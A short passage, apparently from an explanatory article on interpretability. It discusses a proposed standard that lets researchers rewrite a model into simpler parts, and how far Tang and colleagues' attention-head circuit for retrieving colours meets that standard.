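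The proposal also allows researchers to rewrite a model into simpler parts, as long as its outputs stay the same. In the proposal's example, a model that identifies an animal and its colour mixes the two tasks together, and the rewritten version separates them. The new version may be much easier to explain, but an explanation of its parts might not be faithful to the original model.

Tang and colleagues' circuit nearly meets the standard, because following their descriptions from head to head gives the right colours. Their account of one step, however, is still a hypothesis. The retrieval heads supply the positions of a symbol and of the function word, and the network must compare these positions to work out which item the colour came from. Tang and colleagues show that the result of this comparison reaches the output head, but not how the network makes the comparison.
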